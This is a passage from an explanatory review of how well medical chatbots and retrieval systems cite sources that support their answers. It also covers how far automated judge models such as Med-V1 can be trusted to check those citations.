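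| GPT-4 | 4.2 | 42.2% | 22.7% | 3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.8 | 25.2% | 13.7% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Medium | 3.3 | 21.9% | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.6 | 14.3% | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Only 41% to 69% of the links from the four models without web search worked, compared with 99% for GPT-4 with search. Many of the four models' working links supported nothing in the answer (44% for GPT-4 without search and about two-thirds for the other three).

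When GPT-4 with search gave a working link, the source supported some part of the answer 96% of the time. But its answers averaged 6.2 statements and only 1.7 working sources, and the statements went beyond what the sources contained. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been adding information from its training to what it had found.

Some statements from GPT-4 with search contradicted the sources it cited. In one example from Stanford HAI, it wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but the cited source concluded that the evidence did not support this.

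GPT-4 with search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of those based on Reddit posts. A question written from a Mayo Clinic page has an answer on a single page that a search engine can find, which may not be true of a worried person's description of several symptoms. The overall figure of 54% therefore depends on drawing questions equally from the three websites, and a chatbot used mainly by patients could do considerably worse.

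### From single statements to whole answers

About half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported by their sources. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% (0.7⁵) of answers with five statements would be fully supported. The unsupported statements must therefore cluster in some answers.

Differences in answer length could explain part of this, because short answers pass more easily. If each statement has a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with one statement passes 70% of the time and an answer with ten passes 3% of the time. The table's last column uses each model's average length, so it somewhat understates the pass rate that a mixture of short and long answers would produce. But length alone probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-4 with search. A mixture would reach 54% if, for example, 78% of answers had one statement and the rest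 had about 25 each, which hardly fits an instruction to write two or three sentences.

A better explanation is that some answers contain no supported statements. GPT-4 with search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, and every statement in those answers counts as unsupported. If we set aside 20% of answers and assume that all answers are equally long, the support rate for statements in the remaining answers rises to 87%. If those statements were supported independently of one another, we would expect 33% of all answers to be fully supported, up from the earlier prediction of 10% but still well short of 54%.

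The type of question probably explains much of the remaining gap. If one good page answers the whole question, it tends to support every statement in the answer. Without such a page, several statements may be unsupported at once.

Because unsupported statements are clustered, an answer that contains one tends to contain several. If 69.4% of statements are supported, 54.3% of answers are fully supported, and all answers are equally long, then only about a third of the statements in the other answers are supported, since (0.694 − 0.543) ÷ 0.457 = 0.33. If those answers are twice as long as the fully supported ones, the figure is about half. Either way, a reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer has good reason to doubt the others.

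The response-level rate is a poor way to compare chatbots that write answers of different lengths. If each statement independently had a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 30 statements would be fully supported only 21% of the time.

### Newer systems

SourceCheckup tested models that are no longer current, and no one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is a study of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,474 of them between September 16 and 18, 2026, using health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set. They then used a model called HallOumi to check whether the pages cited for each statement supported it.

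HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. In one overview that failed this check, Google told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave this advice. In a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi found support for 54, while human coders found support for 67. After correcting for this difference, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%).

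This doesn't mean search-based answers have become worse since GPT-4o. Agnoli and colleagues tested each statement only against the pages cited for it, while SourceCheckup accepts any source in the answer. Agnoli and colleagues also used longer and more complicated questions than most searches. However, they left uncited statements out of the support rate, and a further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. If those claims counted as unsupported, as they could in SourceCheckup, HallOumi's rate would fall from 47.1% to 33.4% (5,735 of 17,171).

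The measured citation accuracy of research agents, which run many searches before they answer, also depends heavily on whether partial support counts. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved biomedical questions, a judge model checked 4,649 real citations from GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. It found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. A second judge found no support in 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so the complete articles may fully support some of the claims rated as partly supported.

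Results outside medicine look better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites results from DRBench, a general test of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

### How often human authors misquote their sources

Medical authors also cite papers for claims the papers do not contain. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies of this problem and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong. A "quotation" here is any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. An update by the same authors, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations and estimated the error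 rate at 16.9%.

About half of these errors were major (8.0% of quotations), which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one case, an author cited sources for a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, but the sources never mentioned the condition. Minor errors occurred in 7.8% of quotations. For example, one author wrote of 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

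The 2025 total is lower at least partly because the counting method changed, so it does not show that authors have become more careful. Many of the older studies counted references, although authors often cite the same reference several times. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in those studies, which increased the denominator and lowered the error rate. When they applied the same method to the original 28 studies, the estimate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no improvement over about 40 years.

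It is tempting to compare the 17% for human authors with the 30% of unsupported statements for GPT-4o, but the two rates measure different things:

- The human studies check only claims that have a citation. None of them reports how often authors leave out a citation they should have given, whereas SourceCheckup counts a statement without a source as unsupported.
- Many of the human studies treat it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that originally appeared elsewhere. Such errors made up 5.3% of quotations. Chatbots do this constantly when they cite health websites, and SourceCheckup counts it as support.
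- The human studies test a claim against the source its author attached to it, while SourceCheckup accepts any source in the answer.
- Most of the human studies examined peer-reviewed research articles, whose authors can spend months on a text and usually know the subject well.

Error rates also vary widely between studies of journal articles. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate between 5% and 46%. Journal articles probably have better citations than the chatbots in SourceCheckup, but we can't tell from these figures how much better.

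A fairer comparison would use the same judge for both. Jin and colleagues came close by running Med-V1 on about 57,000 citations from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. Med-V1 found full or partial support for 54.2% of them. Its results were similar for references that GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote from memory in standard styles, counting only those that led to a real article.

Some of the guideline errors were real. One guideline cited a trial to support the claim that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, although the trial had found no lasting benefit. But guideline panels probably don't get nearly half of their citations wrong, given that people checking journal articles find errors in about a sixth. Because Med-V1 was given only titles and abstracts, it probably missed much of the evidence in the full articles, and it may also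 have missed some of the support for GPT-4o's and GPT-5's claims.

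## How far automated citation checks can be trusted

Nearly every large study of whether sources support a statement relies on a model to judge, because people can't read fast enough. In a preprint, Wu and colleagues compared more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, which would take a doctor more than 2,000 hours at three minutes a pair. Jin and colleagues consider large models such as GPT-5 too expensive for routine checks on this scale, so they built Med-V1 at the US National Library of Medicine as a cheaper replacement.

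### What a check must decide

A judge model receives a claim and a source, and classifies the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or giving too little information to tell. For example, the claim might be that adults with severe kidney disease should take at most 20 mg a day of orbelamine, an invented drug. A drug label that sets the daily limit for these patients at 10 mg contradicts the claim. A trial in adults with healthy kidneys gives too little information, even if its title closely matches the subject of the claim.

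SourceCheckup's judge could answer only "found" or "not found", so the statements it marked as unsupported include both those that the source contradicts and those that the source doesn't address. This matters to readers because only a contradiction gives them a reason to doubt the claim.

### GPT-4 compared with three doctors

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 as the judge on 284 pairs, all taken from GPT-4's own answers. It matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of them. On average, two of the doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time.

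Comparing GPT-4 with the doctors' majority vote slightly overstates how well it did, because a majority vote removes some individual errors and is therefore easier to match than a single doctor. GPT-4 agreed with the three doctors individually 85%, 88% and 81% of the time, or about 85% on average. The doctors agreed with one another at almost exactly the same rate, so GPT-4 did about as well as a fourth doctor would have.

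Both figures may be somewhat high. According to the preprint, the doctors scored whether GPT-4's decision was correct, and people who see a decision before forming their own tend to agree with it. Some agreement also happens by chance. Two people who each randomly marked half the pairs as supported would agree about half the time.

An overall agreement rate doesn't separate citations the judge wrongly rejected from those it wrongly accepted. In a separate check, doctors reviewed 110 pairs of statements and sources from GPT-4 with web search in which the judge had found no support for the statement, and they agreed with the judge on 105. SourceCheckup's finding that about 30% of this system's statements lacked support therefore holds up well, since correcting for these errors would lower it only to about 29%. But the doctors in this check reviewed only rejected pairs, so it doesn't measure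 how many bad citations the judge accepted.

### How Med-V1 learned to judge

A small model needs many worked examples to learn this task, and no group of experts could label a million of them. Jin and colleagues had larger models produce the examples between May and August 2025:

1. They sampled one million PubMed articles. From each title and abstract, GPT-4o-mini wrote one claim that the article should support and one that it should refute.
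2. A search program found the ten PubMed articles closest to each claim, which gave about 20 million pairs.
3. GPT-4o-mini rated every pair. Where a claim's ten articles received a mixture of verdicts, two stronger models, Llama-3.3-70B and o3-mini, rated the pairs as well.
4. The researchers kept a pair if two of the three models gave it the same score and the third was no more than one point away.

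This left 1.5 million pairs, each with a written explanation and a score on a five-point scale. A score of +2 means the article explicitly supports the claim, and +1 means it offers indirect or tentative support. A score of −2 means the article clearly refutes the claim, and −1 means it offers mixed or indirect evidence against it. An article scores 0 if it doesn't settle whether the claim is true or if it covers different patients, treatments or measurements.

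Three people with biomedical training then rated 100 of the pairs and discussed their differences until they agreed. The models' label matched the agreed score exactly in 74 cases, while the raters' own first ratings matched it in only 54, 57 and 69. With the scale reduced to three verdicts, the models' label matched in 87 cases and the individual raters' in 73, 75 and 78. However, step 4 had already removed pairs on which the models disagreed widely, so the sample probably left out many of the hardest cases.

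Med-V1 comes in two versions, one based on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen. Each has three billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Jin and colleagues trained both to reproduce the explanations and scores, then rewarded them for scores close to the label. They tested Med-V1 on 14,274 pairs from five existing datasets, using three verdicts. The two versions' average accuracy was 0.728 and 0.732, up from 0.511 and 0.515 before training. The large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored between 0.717 and 0.736.

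On MedAESQA, the one dataset built from citations in AI-written health answers, Med-V1 scored 0.748 and 0.733, slightly better than GPT-5's 0.703. A model small enough to run cheaply can therefore check these citations about as well as the best models tested.

### Where the remaining errors come from

At an accuracy of 0.73, Med-V1's answers differed from the reference answers in more than a quarter of cases, but some of those reference answers were wrong. Jin and colleagues had two annotators review 100 disagreements for each version of Med-V1, 20 from each dataset.

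| Why Med-V1 and the dataset disagreed | Llama version | Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| Med-V1's verdict was also acceptable | 62 | 65 |
| The claim was unclear or badly formed | 6 | 6 |
| Med-V1 misread or overlooked evidence, or added its own | 10 | 9 |
| Med-V1 read the evidence correctly but drew the wrong conclusion | 22 | 20 |

One dataset marks an article as supporting the claim that software exists for analyzing a certain kind of microscope image, but the article describes how to make such images and doesn't discuss analyzing them. The claim that "a popular treatment" may harm severely ill patients is unclear because it doesn't specify the treatment. The claim about four therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder is also disputed.

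In about 30% of the disagreements, Med-V1 was clearly wrong. For example, it classified an article as supporting a claim about childhood seizures and epilepsy, but wrote in its explanation that the article did not directly confirm the claim.

If 30% of all its disagreements with the labels were real errors, Med-V1 would be wrong about 8% of the time instead of 27%. The 8% figure is probably too low. The annotators read Med-V1's explanation before deciding, and a fluent explanation could have swayed them. They also reviewed only disagreements, so cases where Med-V1 agreed with a wrong label still count as correct. And because they took 20 cases from every dataset, the shares in the table may not hold for the whole test.

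Disputed labels may also explain why such different models score within two percentage points of each other. If some labels are wrong, even a perfect judge can't score 100%, and these datasets can't show which of the good judges is best.

Med-V1 and the people who checked its training labels read only titles and abstracts, so both would miss evidence that appears only in the full article. The error analysis can't detect this weakness. SourceCheckup's judge read the full text of each page, so it didn't have this limitation. Jin and colleagues say that extending Med-V1's method to full articles will first require test sets that mark which passage supports each claim.

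### An audit of clinical guidelines

Med-V1 was fast enough for Jin and colleagues to check about 57,000 citations from 6,152 guidelines, which nobody would have done by hand. Each citation was the only one attached to its statement. The Llama version of Med-V1 flagged about 5% of the statement-citation pairs as contradictions, of which about 1,600 were partial and 1,100 strong.

Two annotators reviewed 50 flags of each kind and confirmed 32 of the 100. Seventeen of the confirmed flags concerned whether a treatment works, and eight concerned risks or causes. For example, one guideline called childhood obesity the most common risk factor for cardiovascular and metabolic disease, but the article it cited had found a weak negative association between childhood body mass index and metabolic measures after adjustment for body mass index.

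The total number of real contradictions is about 700 if all 32 were strong flags and about 1,000 if all were partial, or between 1% and 2% of the citations. So panels of human experts sometimes cite articles that contradict their advice, and on questions that affect treatment. A confirmed flag doesn't make the guideline's advice wrong, because other evidence may support it.

This doesn't cover all the citation errors in guidelines. Med-V1 classified another 41% or so of the cited abstracts as giving too little information, and the annotators didn't review these. An article that never mentions the subject would fall into this group.

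The other 68 flags were not confirmed errors. Some claims were too unclear to check, some abstracts lacked detail that the full article might contain, and sometimes Med-V1 was wrong. An editor who corrected guidelines based only on Med-V1's flags would usually be acting without good grounds. But the flags are useful for deciding what to read, because an editor would have to look at 2,700 pairs instead of 57,000, and about a third of those 2,700 would contain a real problem.

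Doctors confirmed 95% of the rejections they reviewed from SourceCheckup's judge, but annotators confirmed only 32% of Med-V1's flags. The judges, texts and tasks all differed, but part of the gap probably comes from how common the errors were. Nearly a third of GPT-4's statements lacked support, so there were many real errors to find. Contradictions in guidelines are rare, so a judge that is only occasionally wrong can still produce more false alarms than correct flags.

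### Why rare errors make flags less reliable

Shin and colleagues tested an automatic reference checker on 270 cardiology references that experts had already classified, according to Yesil Science. The system used chain of verification, in which a language model typically breaks a check into small questions and answers each separately before reaching a verdict. It found 60 of the 62 bad references, a sensitivity of 96.8%. It correctly passed 98.6% of the sound ones (its specificity), which works out to three false alarms among 208 references.

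The system caught every fabricated and misattributed reference, so the two faulty references it missed must have had other problems. Checking whether a PMID leads to the right article is easier than deciding whether the article supports a claim, so a system that judges support is likely to be less accurate.

Whether a flag is right depends on these two rates and on how many references are bad in the first place:

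share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × share bad) ÷ [(sensitivity × share bad) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share bad)].

The table applies this to 10,000 references. The first row uses the proportion of bad references in the test set, and the second uses GPT-5.5's rate in the cardiology reviews.

| Share of references that are bad | Bad references flagged | Sound references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
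|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2,226 | 108 | 95% |
| 11.5% | 1,113 | 124 | 90% |
| 1% | 97 | 139 | 41% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows. When 1% of references are bad, most of its flags are wrong because it checks 99 sound references for every bad one and sometimes flags a sound one by mistake. A researcher who treated the share of references flagged as the error rate would report 2.4% instead of 1%. As chatbots make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the same checker's flags will be wrong. The checker would be expected to raise about 70 false alarms on the 4,979 OpenEvidence citations, among which Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabrications.

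The 41% figure is very uncertain because the specificity is based on only three false alarms. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.2%. If 1% of references are bad, the share of flags that are correct could then be anywhere from a fifth to three-quarters.

Far fewer than 1% of references in published papers are fabricated. A research letter in *The Lancet* reported an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to its account of the method, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, a program compared 97.1 million references, about 39 per paper, with the records behind their PMIDs. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that false alarms were the greatest technical difficulty. The same article reports 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, or about one in 6,900 references.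 At that rate, a checker with a specificity of 98.6% would raise about 100 false alarms for every fabrication it found.

Topaz's team therefore used several checks. After the program flagged mismatches, a filter removed those caused by garbled text, a language model screened more of them, and human reviewers examined the results. Each stage removes sound references, so errors make up a larger share of what reaches the next stage. Topaz reports that the system was 91% accurate. This figure probably describes how often the final flags were right. It can hardly refer to all 97.1 million references, since a 9% error rate would mean nearly nine million mistakes.

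The rate also depends on what the checker looks for. CIDRAP quotes the auditors as saying that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains some kind of error. A checker that flags any wrong detail will mostly be right, even if many of its finds are trivial. One that flags only invented works needs far higher specificity, and its mistakes do more damage because a false flag amounts to accusing an author of something close to fraud. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that some of the audit's findings pointed to paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. A person ought to confirm a flag for an invented work before anyone acts on it.

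### When the judge shares the author's mistakes

A language model used to check another model's citations may share its errors, because both learned from much the same text. Suppose the chatbot and the judge both learned from old web pages that orbelamine's limit is 20 mg. The chatbot cites a page that discusses the drug in kidney disease but gives no dose. The judge may wrongly accept the page as support because the claim matches its training data. A judge might also favor answers that it wrote itself.

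Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 favored its own answers by having it judge 100 pairs from Claude 2.1. It agreed with the doctors on 89% of these, compared with 88% of the pairs from its own answers. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because with only 100 pairs the 89% figure could easily be off by six percentage points in either direction. GPT-4 could also have been too lenient with its own answers and too strict with Claude's, but wrong equally often on both.

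Reading a source is easier for a language model than remembering one. When GPT-5 wrote PMIDs from memory, Med-V1 found no support for most of them. But when given the abstracts, GPT-5 judged support about as accurately as any model that Jin and colleagues tested. A model that cites badly from memory may therefore still be good at checking citations. This argument is weaker when the model that writes an answer and the model that checks it misread a source in the same way, for example by treating a guideline's "may consider" as a firm recommendation.

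Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Jin and colleagues compared their panel's labels with the human consensus, the panel matched 74 of 100 scores, only one more than its best member. The other two members matched 62 and 70. Two of the three models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, came from OpenAI, and the researchers later used Med-V1 to judge OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Med-V1 rejected nearly all of GPT-4o's PMID citations, so it can't have been very lenient. But most of the cited articles were on unrelated subjects, and a bias would matter more in close cases.

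The most dependable remedy is to have people judge a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts, then use their judgments to correct the overall rate. Agnoli and colleagues did something like this for Google's AI Overviews. The correction works even if the model checking the citations shares errors with the model that wrote the answers, as long as the human coders don't share them too. But a small sample makes the corrected estimate imprecise. Theirs had only 100 statements, which gave a confidence interval 24 percentage points wide.

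People also miss fabricated references. Topaz, who studies AI, told 林 that he became interested in them after an AI tool added one to a commentary he was writing. He had checked every citation but missed the fabricated one, which the journal's editor questioned.

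## Answering from retrieved documents, and whether the answer rests on them

A judge model can check whether a citation supports its claim, but to learn why a citation fails, researchers have to trace the answer through the system that produced it. The designers of a retrieval system choose a collection of documents. For each question, the system forms a search query, ranks the passages it finds and gives the top ones to a language model. The model selects what to use and writes the answer, and either the model or a further search attaches the citations.

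*Almanac* (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023) described an early medical system built this way. It searched a list of trusted websites, cut each article into chunks of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and scored how closely each chunk matched the question. If no chunk scored above a set threshold, the model was instructed to reply that it lacked the information rather than give an unsupported answer.

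Physicians compared Almanac with the March 23 version of ChatGPT on 130 clinical questions. Almanac's factuality score was 18 percentage points higher on average. But the score combined sound reasoning, a valid citation and agreement with medical consensus, so we can't tell how much more often the advice was right. The two systems also ran on different language models. The physicians still preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time, although clinicians in a later test with 314 questions preferred Almanac.

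An overall score like this can't show which stage helped or failed. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (November 2025) had 18 medical experts examine the stages separately. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half were questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service, and half were long cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers divided an expert's answer to each question into "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs.

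### Finding the right passages

If the collection a system searches lacks the document that answers a question, the system can at best cite something close to it. If the collection holds only an old guideline, the reader gets outdated advice with an accurate citation. A very broad collection can return irrelevant passages. Kim and colleagues searched PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks, the medical reference StatPearls, and Wikipedia. When they asked, "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search returned passages about a comic-book villain named Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the villain. A reader would notice that mistake at once, but would probably miss one that confuses two similar diseases. Almanac's short list of medical websites would have excluded those passages, but it risks leaving more questions unanswered.

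Many systems search with the user's own words. In a long case history, details unrelated to the diagnosis can lead the search to the wrong documents, while a very short question may leave out what matters. The system then answers a related question instead of the one asked. When asked how long "this year's flu" usually lasts, both models correctly gave the length of the illness from memory. With retrieval, they gave the length of the flu season, probably because the search had returned passages about past epidemics.

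One remedy is to have the model reason to a provisional answer and then search with that text. Kim and colleagues tried this on a set of exam questions, and an automatic filter rated 32% of the retrieved passages as relevant, compared with 13% for searches using the original questions. However, a wrong provisional diagnosis could lead the search to papers on the wrong disease. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024) points out that most medical systems search only once, and proposes letting the model send further queries before it answers.

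A common way to rank passages is to convert the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Kim and colleagues kept the top 16 passages for each question and counted a passage as relevant if it fully or partially supported at least one must-have statement.

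Only 22% of the passages were relevant (28% for the patients' questions and 15% for the exam cases). For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The passages supported only a third of the must-have statements, so for the rest the models could rely only on what they had learned in training.

These figures use a strict definition of relevance. A passage about the right disease counts as irrelevant if it contains none of the facts in the expert's answer, even if it contains other true and useful ones. But a doctor who needs the facts in the expert's answer gains little from a passage that is only about the right disease.

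Ranking by meaning can also confuse similar things. For the statement that chlorotoxin is a peptide (a short chain of amino acids), Wang and colleagues' meaning-based search returned a document on calitoxin, another toxin, which doesn't support the statement. When they used Llama-3-8B to write answers and then searched for sources, a search that matched exact words found full support for 77.5% of statements, compared with 65.9% for the meaning-based search. Matching words first and then ranking those results by meaning raised this slightly to 77.8%. Matching exact names matters in medicine because two drugs with similar uses can have very different safe doses.

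Matching exact words isn't always the better choice, though. In a test on four guidelines, Zhang and colleagues had a language model read summaries of the sections and pick which ones to retrieve. The model found the right section more often than either kind of search. This is practical with four guidelines, but a model can't read 24 million summaries for every question.

### Choosing passages and writing the answer

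After receiving passages, the model must select which to use. Kim and colleagues matched every reference in the model's answers to the passages it had received.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| References per answer | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Relevant passages cited per answer | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant passages cited per answer | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Share of the relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
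| Share of references that came from no retrieved passage | 10.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of those that nobody could find | 13.3% | 77.2% |

Of the passages the models cited, 41% were relevant for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama, compared with about 22% if passages had been picked at random. More than half were still irrelevant, so a reader who opens these references will often find a real paper that doesn't contain the main facts of the answer.

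The last two rows of the table show that retrieval doesn't prevent invented references. Multiplying them gives the share of all references that nobody could trace, about 1% for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama, even though both models were given 16 real passages. A small model may therefore still need checks that its references exist, which people usually associate with chatbots answering from memory.

The model can also misuse a passage when it writes. For example, GPT-4o without retrieval correctly called a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave 25 as the upper limit in a different context. In another case, a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time. GPT-4o answered 400 mg, which appeared often in the retrieved studies because researchers often use it as the standard single dose,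 not because anyone had found it to be the safest. In both cases, the reader sees a specific number and a genuine source for it.

The answers did not improve overall with retrieval. The share that were entirely correct fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, which chance might explain, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true. However, results were worse with retrieval in nearly every comparison in the study. On the full set of exam questions from which the 100 cases came, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama.

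The effect of retrieval on completeness depended on what the search found. The next table gives the share of must-have statements that the answers covered, without and then with retrieval.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, and the model cited it | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved, but the model did not cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
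| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the system found the evidence and the model cited it. Otherwise, models left out facts they had included when answering without retrieval, possibly because the other passages interfered. The gains in the top row may be somewhat inflated, because a model that covers a fact is more likely to cite the passage containing it.

Kim and colleagues then combined the provisional-answer search with a filter, trained on the experts' judgments, that removes irrelevant passages. Compared with answering from memory, this raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on one set of multiple-choice questions and 8.2 on another. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets, and nothing on three easier ones. These are the best results from several settings for the number of passages. They are accuracy scores on exam questions,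 so we don't know whether the citations improved.

Other studies have found larger benefits from retrieval. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and retrieval raised the share of correct yes-or-no answers from 71.4% to 82.9%. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Each BioASQ question comes with documents known to contain the answer, and Wang and colleagues searched PubMed, where such documents are easy to find. The patients' questions in the study by Kim and colleagues weren't written with a particular paper in mind, so the collection may not answer some of them, and retrieval can hardly help with those.

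### Citing while writing, or finding sources afterwards

Wang and colleagues built MedCite to test different ways of attaching citations. They compared three methods:

- *Citing while writing.* The system retrieves documents, and the model adds citations to them as it writes.
- *Finding sources afterwards.* The model writes from memory. The system then searches PubMed for documents on each statement, and a language model chooses which to cite.
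- *MedCite's double pass.* The model retrieves documents and cites them as it writes. The system then runs a new search for each statement, combines the new citations with the original ones and removes duplicates.

They scored the results on citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements that their cited documents, taken together, fully support. Precision is the share of citations that at least partially support their statement. An answer with one fully supporting citation and nine uncited statements would have perfect precision but poor recall.

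| Model | Method | Citation recall and precision | Correct answers, BioASQ | Correct answers, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Citing while writing | 51–57% | 92.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | Finding sources afterwards | 76–82% | 87.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | Double pass | 84–89% | 92.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Citing while writing | 30–39% | 85.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Finding sources afterwards | 62–72% | 72.1% | 55.8% |
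| Llama-3-8B | Double pass | 68–75% | 85.0% | 69.4% |

Each range covers recall and precision on both sets of questions. The separate values are uncertain because the published combined scores imply that two columns are switched in some rows.

The most useful comparison is between citing while writing and the double pass, because they give the same answers with different citations. For GPT-4o, the new search in the double pass raised the scores from just over half to about 85%. Documents that match the question may not cover every statement in the answer, so a search for the statement itself is more likely to find support.

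Finding sources after writing the answer also gave much better citations than citing while writing, but the answers were worse because the model wrote them without documents. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o was right only about half the time, yet its citation scores were around 80%. A system can therefore find good support for statements that don't answer the question correctly.

Retrieval lowered citation scores in one comparison. When Llama-3-8B wrote from memory, documents found in a later search fully supported 59% of its statements. When it wrote from retrieved documents, those found in the same kind of search supported only 49%, although the answers were more accurate. This may be because a model writing from memory makes general statements that many papers repeat, while a model given a particular study reports details found only in that study, which a new search could easily miss.

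With UltraMedical, a small model trained for medicine, the double pass scored lower than finding sources afterwards on at least two of the four measures. A language model did all the scoring, and the best models Wang and colleagues tried for this job agreed with doctors only moderately, and less than the doctors agreed with each other. The gap between 54% and 85% recall for GPT-4o is too large to be explained by scoring errors, but differences of a few points between methods may not be meaningful.

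Saxena and colleagues compared the two basic methods on four general datasets and found more of a trade-off. Adding citations after drafting covered more statements with competitive accuracy, while citing during writing favored precision. Retrieval quality mattered most under both methods. For high-stakes uses such as healthcare, they recommend adding or checking citations after drafting, and keeping citation during writing for strict verification of individual claims. MedCite's results support this advice if the aim is to give as many statements as possible a source that supports them.

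### Support without reliance

A reader can use such a citation to find support for a statement, but not to learn where the chatbot got it. For example, two chatbots might both give 20 mg as the limit for orbelamine, the fictional drug introduced earlier, and cite its current label. If the first took the limit from the label, while the second already had it from training and found the label afterwards, only the first chatbot's citation is faithful.

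Suppose regulators cut the limit to 10 mg and the manufacturer updates the label. The first chatbot changes its answer, because its answer depends on the label. The second still writes 20 mg and looks for a document that supports it, such as an old hospital web page.

Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to detect citations that a model, like the second chatbot, adds to an answer it already had. The highest share of such citations they found was 57%, and their examples concern general knowledge.

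Results from Kim and colleagues are weak evidence that the same thing happens in medicine. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were true, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one and 96.4% when it supplied a reference of its own. If its statements had come from the passages, irrelevant ones should have lowered accuracy more, so GPT-4o had probably learned most of these facts in training. But the experts judged relevance against the must-have statements, so an "irrelevant" passage could still support the sentence that cited it. The choice of passage seemed to matter more for Llama, with 93.8% of statements true when the passage was relevant and 85.5% when it was irrelevant.

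### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss examined the calculations inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see what makes a model cite. Their questions came from PopQA, a collection of simple factual questions. They used no medical text, and the paper mentions medicine only as a reason the problem matters.

The researchers ran each question twice. In one run, the prompt included a short document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it included an unrelated sentence with the same structure. They instructed the model to add the marker "[1]" only if it used the document. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model could either open a bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a period. The gap between the model's scores for these two symbols shows how strongly it leans towards citing.

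Van Dort and Heuss then used a technique called activation patching. As a model processes text, each of its components produces intermediate numbers. The researchers copied one component's numbers from the run with the relevant document into the run with the unrelated one, and measured how much of the tendency to cite came back:

share restored = (gap after copying − gap with unrelated document) ÷ (gap with relevant document − gap with unrelated document).

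A result of 0 means the component made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored citing. The researchers also copied numbers in the other direction to see which components are necessary for citing.

Many components each contributed a little to citing and none controlled it alone, but disrupting certain ones had a large effect. Damaging one component in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. The process seemed to begin early in the model's calculations, when it matched "Uganda" in the question to "Uganda" in the document. Replacing the numbers at that one word was enough to turn citing on or off, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs.

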